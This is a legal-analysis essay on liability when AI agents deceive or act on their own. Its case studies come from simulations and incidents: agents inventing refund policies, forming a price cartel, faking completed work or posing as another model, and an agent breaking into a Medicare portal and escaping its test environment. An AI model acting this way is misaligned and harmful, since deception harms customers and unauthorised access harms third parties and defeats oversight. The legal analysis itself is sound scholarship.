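US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, Senate bill *S. 2937*, on 29 September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Hawley. A court therefore could not dismiss a claim under the Act on the ground that a chatbot is a service.

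According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, the bill would let people sue developers on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. Breaking a safety law would count as a defect, and a court could sometimes infer a defect from the incident itself. Developers would have some protection from strict liability if a deployer had made a major unauthorised change. They would find it harder to argue that a danger was obvious if the user was under 18. The bill also covers deployers' liability and contract terms that limit liability.

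Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict, so states could keep stronger rules. The bill might not resolve the speech question, because Congress cannot remove a constitutional defence by calling something a product.

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and gained two more sponsors, Peter Welch and Angus King, in March 2026. It has not become law. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

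### Judging a system by what it does

Google's point about "dynamic outputs" suggests a broader objection to examining an AI agent's design. The agent selects among actions that its maker never considered individually, so it might be better to judge its conduct by the standard of a careful courier.

Suppose a delivery robot turns across a cyclist's path and injures her. Under a conduct standard, she could win by showing that a careful courier would have waited. To prove a design defect under the risk-utility test, she would probably need an expert to examine the robot's software and identify a safer alternative. If the robot injured people half as often as human couriers did and nobody knew how to build a better one, its design would probably not be defective, but the delivery company would still have to pay under a conduct standard.

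Supporters of product liability can reply that it already lets courts consider how a system behaves. A jury that applies the consumer-expectations test does not need to find the fault in the software. American courts can also infer a defect from the kind of accident that a defect ordinarily causes, and the European presumption about obvious malfunctions works similarly. If a robot drove off a footbridge onto a pedestrian, few courts would insist that an expert explain how it was trained.

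Letting a system choose its actions is also a design decision. The maker decides which actions are available, which need a human's approval, and when the system must stop. If an AI agent resets a mail server to delete one email, the owner can argue that the maker should have required confirmation before any step the agent could not reverse. This argument is a good one when safeguards are missing, and it gives the maker a reason to fix every copy instead of just paying for one accident.

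The reply does not help the cyclist if the robot simply misjudged her speed. Even the best available system will sometimes make this ordinary error, and it is not an obvious malfunction. Her product liability claim would depend on whether a court thought people were entitled to expect robots to avoid such errors. A conduct standard would help her more. It would be less useful to Garcia, because no human job closely resembles that of a companion chatbot that talks to huge numbers of people at all hours. A court would first have to choose between the standards of a careful friend, a novelist and a therapist. It can assess a missing age check without making that choice.

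Product liability also requires that someone has put the product on the market. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states' October suits complain of "rogue" agents that act against their users' intentions, and cite OpenAI's admissions about the break-in at Hugging Face. Iowa has a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. An agent that escapes during a company's own tests may not be a product that anyone has bought or used. Its victims would then have to rely on negligence, or on a rule that holds the company liable for the agent's conduct.

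## Who is responsible when a system obeys, errs or departs from its instructions

Negligence law, product liability and a rule that makes a company liable for its agent's conduct can each assign the same loss to a different party. Suppose a hardware retailer sells pumps through an AI sales agent, which a software vendor built on another company's model. A homeowner asks the agent whether a $900 pump will switch to its battery by itself if the power fails. The agent says it will, but in fact someone has to flip a switch. A storm cuts the power while she is away, and her basement floods, causing $60,000 in damage.

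Assume that the pump worked as its manufacturer intended, that the homeowner had good reason to believe the answer, and that the terms of sale validly limit claims for broken promises to the price of the pump. The answer may have become part of her contract with the retailer, but suing for breach of contract would get her only $900. To recover the rest of her losses, she needs a claim that does not depend on the contract.

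A manager at the retailer who knew that the pump was not automatic might have ordered the agent to give the false answer (the ordered lie). Or the manager might have written "mention the automatic battery", thinking only of a more expensive model, and the agent applied this to every pump (the misreading). Or the manager might have told the agent to increase sales but never to mislead anyone, and the agent misled the homeowner anyway because it predicted that the truth would lose the sale (the forbidden lie).

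The people likely to owe her the $60,000 are:

| | AI as instrument | Agency rules applied to AI | AI as product | AI as legal person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered lie | The retailer, for fraud | The retailer, for fraud | Also the vendor or developer, if a safer design would have refused | The retailer and the system |
| Misreading | Anyone who was careless; otherwise nobody | The retailer, if a careful clerk would have answered correctly | The vendor or developer, if the system was defective | The system, as far as its money goes |
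| Forbidden lie | Anyone who was careless; otherwise nobody | The retailer | The vendor or developer, if the system was defective | The system, as far as its money goes |

### The ordered lie

The four views nearly agree about the ordered lie. If the agent is an instrument, the manager used it to lie to the homeowner, as he might have used a false label, and the retailer is liable because the manager was doing its work. Agency rules give the same result, since a principal who orders a wrong is responsible for it. The retailer would remain liable even if whoever passed on the lie were liable too. A human clerk who did so knowingly would be, and an AI system might be if it had legal duties of its own, such as the duty to obey the law that O'Keefe and colleagues propose.

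Roman law also distinguished ordered from unordered acts. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) recounts that enslaved people in Rome were not legal persons but could trade with a fund called a *peculium*. Creditors could recover the full amount from the master if he had ordered the deal, but no more than the fund was worth if the deal merely related to managing it. Under a similar rule for AI, the retailer would owe $60,000 for the ordered lie, but perhaps only $5,000 for the forbidden one if it had entrusted only that much to the agent. A retailer could then limit its losses by keeping the fund small, as it could by setting up a separate company with few assets.

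If the retailer is insolvent, the homeowner may want to sue the vendor or the developer. She could argue that a properly designed sales agent would have refused the order. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this obedience but usually did not eliminate it.

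That finding helps the homeowner prove foreseeability, because a developer can hardly be surprised that its model obeyed a dishonest order, but it helps her less with causation. She would have to show that the missing safeguard would probably have stopped the model from obeying this order. Even if she did, a court might hold the retailer alone responsible for the manager's deliberate fraud.

### The misreading and the arithmetic of fault

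Nobody meant to deceive the homeowner in the misreading case, so under the instrument view she has to prove that somebody was careless. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known American formula for carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A person is negligent if they failed to take a precaution whose burden was less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

Suppose the retailer could have paid $4,000 a year to have every answer checked against the product's data sheet, and that this would have removed a 5 percent yearly chance of the flood. The expected loss is 0.05 × $60,000, or $3,000 a year. Because the check would have cost more than that, the retailer was not negligent in doing without it, and the homeowner bears the whole $60,000. Judges usually just ask juries what a reasonable person would have done, but a retailer's lawyers would still compare the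 cost of the check with the expected loss.

Under strict liability, either the retailer or the maker of the agent would pay the $60,000, depending on the rule. There would be just as many floods, because the check costs $4,000 and would prevent only $3,000 a year in expected damages.

But it could change whether the retailer uses the agent at all. Suppose the agent saves $2,500 a year compared with a human clerk who would never make this mistake. Under negligence law, the retailer uses the agent and keeps the $2,500, while its customers bear an expected loss of $3,000. If the retailer has to pay for the floods, using the agent leaves it $500 a year worse off than employing the clerk. These numbers illustrate Lior's argument about the amount of risky activity.

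The result also depends on how many people the precaution protects. If two customers faced the same risk, the expected loss would be $6,000, and leaving out the $4,000 check would be negligent. A vendor that supplies 200 such retailers might be able to add the check to all their agents for little more than $4,000, preventing $600,000 in expected losses. So the vendor can be negligent for leaving out the check even if the retailer acted reasonably in doing so. But the homeowner has no contract with the vendor, and would first have to persuade a court that the vendor owed her a duty of care.

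Adding the model number to the instruction would have been an even easier precaution, taking the manager only a few seconds. If he should have realised that the agent might apply the instruction to every pump, the retailer was negligent by the same calculation, however expensive the automatic check was.

### Why the agent must first have done wrong

Under agency rules, the homeowner would not have to prove that the retailer itself was careless, but the retailer would not be liable for every false answer. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by the employee. If a human clerk had received the same vague instruction, a court would ask whether a careful clerk would have checked the data sheet before answering. The retailer would be vicariously liable if so, but not if any careful clerk would have made the same mistake.

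Under Ayres and Balkin's objective test, a court could apply the clerk's standard to the software by analogy. The homeowner would probably win, because a clerk can check a data sheet in a minute. The $4,000 price of an automatic check would not matter, because the court would judge the answer, not the retailer's budget.

The price would matter again in a product claim against the vendor or developer if the court weighed the design's risks against the cost of a safer design. The homeowner would do better under the test based on what ordinary users expect. She would also have to answer the argument that one false sentence is information and not a product defect.

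### Frolics, detours and forbidden lies

If the agent lies despite its instructions, the retailer's natural defence is that it told the agent not to mislead anyone. Courts have long rejected this defence when employees disobey. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), an English bus company had ordered its drivers in writing not to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver pulled across the path of a rival bus and overturned it. The company was still liable because he was doing his job, although in a way it had forbidden.

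Employers are not liable for everything their employees do, however. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), an English judge distinguished a servant who makes a detour while on his master's business from one who goes on "a frolic of his own". An employer is liable if its delivery driver hits someone while taking a longer route to avoid traffic, but usually not if he does so after borrowing the van for a weekend at the beach. The Restatement's test for the scope of employment makes much the same distinction.

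The forbidden lie is much closer to *Limpus* than to the weekend at the beach. The agent was doing its job by talking to a customer, and the lie helped to sell the retailer's pump. A misaligned act is therefore not outside the scope of employment just because the company prohibited it. Under the Restatement, a principal can also be liable when someone with apparent authority deceives a customer, even if he does it purely for his own benefit.

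A harder case would be an AI sales agent that used the retailer's computers to mine cryptocurrency and damaged a customer's data in the process. A clerk who did this to enrich herself would be on a frolic. With software, it is hard to say whose purpose the mining served. A court could look for a purpose in the agent's written reasoning or ask whether the act was a way of doing the assigned task. The second approach seems better because it doesn't require the court to determine the software's actual purpose.

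The employer might then not be liable for acts unrelated to the task. But the case for excusing the company is weak because, as Lior argued, an AI system has no private life.

If the law treats the agent as only an instrument, the homeowner will find it harder to recover for a lie that the retailer had forbidden. A fraud claim would probably fail, because no human at the retailer knew of the lie or was indifferent to the truth. She could still sue for negligence, but the retailer would reply that it had expressly prohibited deception. Whether that prohibition was a sufficient precaution depends partly on how likely a sales agent was to deceive customers anyway.

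### Evidence from simulated and real agents

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School tested this kind of risk with Andon Labs, a company that studies AI models in realistic business operations. According to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026), 20 commercial models each ran a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500 and a small stock of snacks and drinks. The researchers told the models to maximise profits, without telling them to break rules or forbidding it.

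The agents negotiated with suppliers, set prices and answered complaints. Some denied refunds by claiming that defects were normal variation, or invented company policies to avoid returns. Soltes said that the misconduct "was not an accident" and that the agents did it deliberately to raise profits. In *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously?*, Nair (2026) describes a May 2026 study from New York University that appears to be the same research, and warns that victims may have no legal recourse because nobody can identify a defendant. This seems too pessimistic for customers like the homeowner, who knows which retailer deceived her but has difficulty proving that it was at fault.

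The agents in the experiment paid a fee of $2 a day plus a charge for the text they processed, so thinking longer cost them money. According to their reasoning logs, some went from deciding refunds carefully to dismissing most requests, often without review. A judge can assess a company's choice to put its own agent under similar pressure, even if the company never ordered it to refuse refunds.

The researchers did not tell the agents whether they could deceive customers, so the study does not show that agents do so when told not to. Lying despite a prohibition is a more serious failure. There is some evidence that prohibitions do not always work, including the blackmail tests the Law Commission described, but those tests involved threats to replace the models, not ordinary sales.

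So (2026), in *The Profit Alignment Problem*, measures the effect of an ordinary business instruction. In 3,600 trials with eight models, adding a line about maximising profitability to otherwise identical prompts made the models 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss an ambiguous sign of a safety problem and 13.9 points less likely to recommend telling the board, although the prompts did not ask them to play down risks.

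A retailer that tells its agent to increase sales should therefore expect some pressure on the agent's honesty, even if it adds a warning. The effect that So measured is modest and concerned different decisions, so it cannot be used directly in the pump calculation. But even a small change can matter. If a sales target raised the chance of the false answer from 5 to 7 percent, the expected loss would rise from $3,000 to $4,200. That is more than the $4,000 cost of the check, so omitting the check would become negligent.

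Deception also occurs outside simulations. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects incidents from public reports. In most of these incidents, agents pretended to have done work. One agent was asked by its user to start another company's model, failed, and then posed as that model for seven hours. The chatbot Grok told users over several months about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist. These incidents make it harder for a company to call deception by an AI agent unforeseeable, although public reports cannot establish how common such deception is.

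A false statement alone does not show whether the agent misread its instructions or lied. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) criticises earlier tests for counting statements as deceptive without first checking that the model knew the truth. It therefore verifies that an agent knows a fact, such as a customer's entitlement to a refund, before measuring whether the agent is honest about it. An expert in the homeowner's case could run a similar test by giving the agent the same data sheet and asking it, without any pressure to sell, how the pump works.

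### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, the retailer can no longer defend itself by blaming the AI system's autonomy. AB 316 has barred defendants from doing so since 1 January 2026. The Assembly approved the final text by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists the industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce among the bill's opponents.

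The ban covers all three companies in the pump case, because the developer trained the model, the vendor adapted it and the retailer used it. But the law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted". It removes a defence without creating a claim, so the homeowner still bears the loss if nobody was careless and the agent was not defective.

The statute also preserves other defences, and an analysis from the California Legislature (2025) notes that the Senate clarified this by amendment in September 2025. The retailer could therefore still dispute foreseeability by arguing that it had no reason to expect the forbidden lie. That comes close to arguing that the agent acted on its own, so courts will have to separate the two arguments. They could sensibly let the retailer describe what it knew and how it tested the agent, without accepting the agent's independence as an excuse in itself.

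Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants can also point to the fault of "any other person or entity". Suppose a jury found the retailer 50 percent at fault, the vendor 30 percent, and the homeowner 20 percent because she ignored a clear warning in the manual. Her damages would fall to $48,000. California generally lets a claimant collect all her financial losses from any one defendant at fault, so she could recover the full $48,000 from the retailer, which could then seek the vendor's share. The agent is not legally a person or entity, so the jury apparently could not assign it a share that nobody would pay.

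### Crimes that require intent

AB 316 concerns claims for damages. In a prosecution, as Just Security explains, the government generally has to prove both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*). The manager who ordered the lie had both, and using software to deliver it does not change that. The misreading is not fraud, because nobody tried to deceive anyone.

The forbidden lie is the difficult case because no human had a guilty mind, as in the Law Commission's example of the misled investors. Thomas (2021) explains in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad—Worse, It's Too Narrow* that American prosecutors can convict a business for virtually any crime its employee commits. Thomas thinks this rule covers both too much conduct and too little. Software makes the second problem worse because no employee has committed a crime that could be attributed to the retailer.

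Mukherjee and Chang propose a method for finding human fault behind such acts without treating the AI system as a person. A court would examine how the system pursues goals as a proxy for human intent, its ability to predict results as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for the care the law requires. The court would then use an "Operational Agency Graph" to map how developers, deployers, users and other systems influenced the outcome.

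A user might ask an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system might create further agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user did not do the copying, did not know about it and could not supervise it, while the developer can say that its product has many lawful uses. Existing rules may therefore make neither of them liable.

In the case of the forbidden lie, the agent's logs might show that it aimed to close the sale and predicted that the truth would prevent this. The lack of a check against the data sheet would count as a weak safeguard. The graph would link the sales target to the retailer, and the missing check to whoever decided to leave it out. This is a useful way to organise the evidence in a negligence case, and a company with good safeguards could use it in its defence.

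The method is less convincing as proof of a crime. A manager who told the agent never to mislead anyone did not intend fraud just because the agent pursued sales too hard. The logs might show that he had seen earlier lies and ignored them, which could make him reckless, but recklessness is enough only for some crimes and often not for fraud. If courts treated the agent's apparent intent as the manager's own, they would punish him for an intent he did not have.

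Reasoning logs also need careful interpretation. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) compares factual claims in agents' emails with the records of a simulated market. A separate language model reads the reasoning that preceded each email and judges whether the sender planned to mislead. This is more systematic than picking out damning sentences, but it relies on one model's interpretation of another's logged reasoning, and that reasoning may not reflect what produced the email. *Scheming in the wild* found no clear cases of such unfaithful reasoning in public reports, but suggests that they may be too subtle to notice outside experiments.

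### Cartels made by software

Price-fixing poses a similar problem, because a cartel needs an agreement. In the Harvard simulation, three agents formed a cartel they called the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up after one of them found another undercutting the agreed prices and called this a "declaration of war". *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, which describes a simulation also set on Bay Street, reproduces an email inviting a rival to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

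Daniel Glad, a criminal enforcement official in the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, has said the decisive element is the agreement among competitors, whether they coordinate through a spreadsheet or a large language model. That settles the easy case, in which rival companies knowingly feed confidential data into a shared pricing system. If three retailers' AI agents agreed on prices overnight and no human knew, prosecutors would still have to show that the retailers themselves had agreed. That would be much easier to show if a manager had read the agents' emails the next morning and left the prices in place.

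According to Daily Journal's *DOJ antitrust official warns AI pricing systems could trigger criminal collusion cases*, Glad also warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance". He pointed out that automated systems often leave more records than traditional conspiracies. Those records may help prosecutors find out what managers knew, but they cannot prove knowledge that no manager had.

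### People who work for the software

An AI agent can also bring humans into a crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for physical tasks. One advertisement asked someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man at the door of a club in Barcelona. Krook worries that an agent could divide a crime into jobs that look just as harmless.

Suppose the sales agent hires a man to visit the homeowner, pose as an independent plumber and recommend the pump. If he knows that the pump is manual and that his job is to deceive her, he may be guilty of fraud himself. If he believes he is giving an honest demonstration, he is an "innocent agent" in criminal law. Courts normally convict the person who used an innocent agent instead of the agent, as they would convict a thief who tricked a porter into carrying out someone else's suitcase. In the forbidden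 lie, a program used the plumber, so there may be nobody to convict.

Krook considers three situations in which a crime involving AI agents might not be traced to a guilty human. In the first, an agent given a lawful task commits a crime on its own initiative. In the second, an anonymous user's intentions cannot be established. In the third, a user orders a crime and a team of agents spreads the work among many people. The user in the third situation is guilty, and the difficulty is mainly in proving it. The first is the true gap in responsibility, because even perfect evidence would not reveal a human who wanted the crime.

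The position is different when software encourages someone who already has criminal plans. Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot companion on the app Replika that he meant to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and it replied, "That's very wise." Police later arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow. Krook thinks a human who had encouraged Chail this way would probably have been guilty as an accessory. English law requires very little encouragement, but the person must intend to encourage. The chatbot could not be an accessory, but the court could still sentence Chail.

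To close the gap, Krook would make users and people hired by AI agents strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. They would also commit a separate, intent-based offence if they knowingly bypassed an AI system's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks, and would have corporate governance duties. Krook rejects punishing the AI agent itself as impractical.

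The offence of bypassing safeguards is the easiest of these to defend, because it punishes something a person chose to do. Strict criminal liability for hired workers seems much too harsh. A courier who earns $20 for carrying a parcel cannot investigate the whole plan, and the developer or the user is far better placed to prevent the crime. Fines without proof of intent are more acceptable for companies, since regulators already use them in areas such as pollution and food safety.

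### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, in a case close to Krook's first situation. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

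There the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

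OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. Nobody noticed the email until the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

A human researcher who did this to get data for a report her employer had assigned would have been on a detour, not a frolic. Agency rules would therefore point to OpenAI as the responsible party. Under the instrument view, a court would ask whether it was careless to give public internet access to an agent without the usual safeguards. The government's losses would be mostly financial, and negligence law often does not compensate such losses. A product claim would be doubtful because OpenAI had not put this agent on the market.

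Criminal liability is even more doubtful, at least under American law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access, and a request to research medical spending does not show that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the law professor Paul Ohm told a US Senate subcommittee around the end of September that hacking laws are poorly suited to acts by AI agents. The case for liability could be stronger if a company learned that its agents were breaking into websites and kept running them the same way.

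Consumer protection law does not have the same gap, because American regulators can act against a deceptive practice without proving intent. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" His description fits the case where the system was told to lie, but it is less helpful for the Medicare breach, where nobody had told the agent to break in.

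The commission has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the investigation reportedly covers safety controls and incidents in which agents left their test environments, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. In Australia, the Medicare breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review by several agencies, and strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. None of these steps is a finding that OpenAI broke the law.
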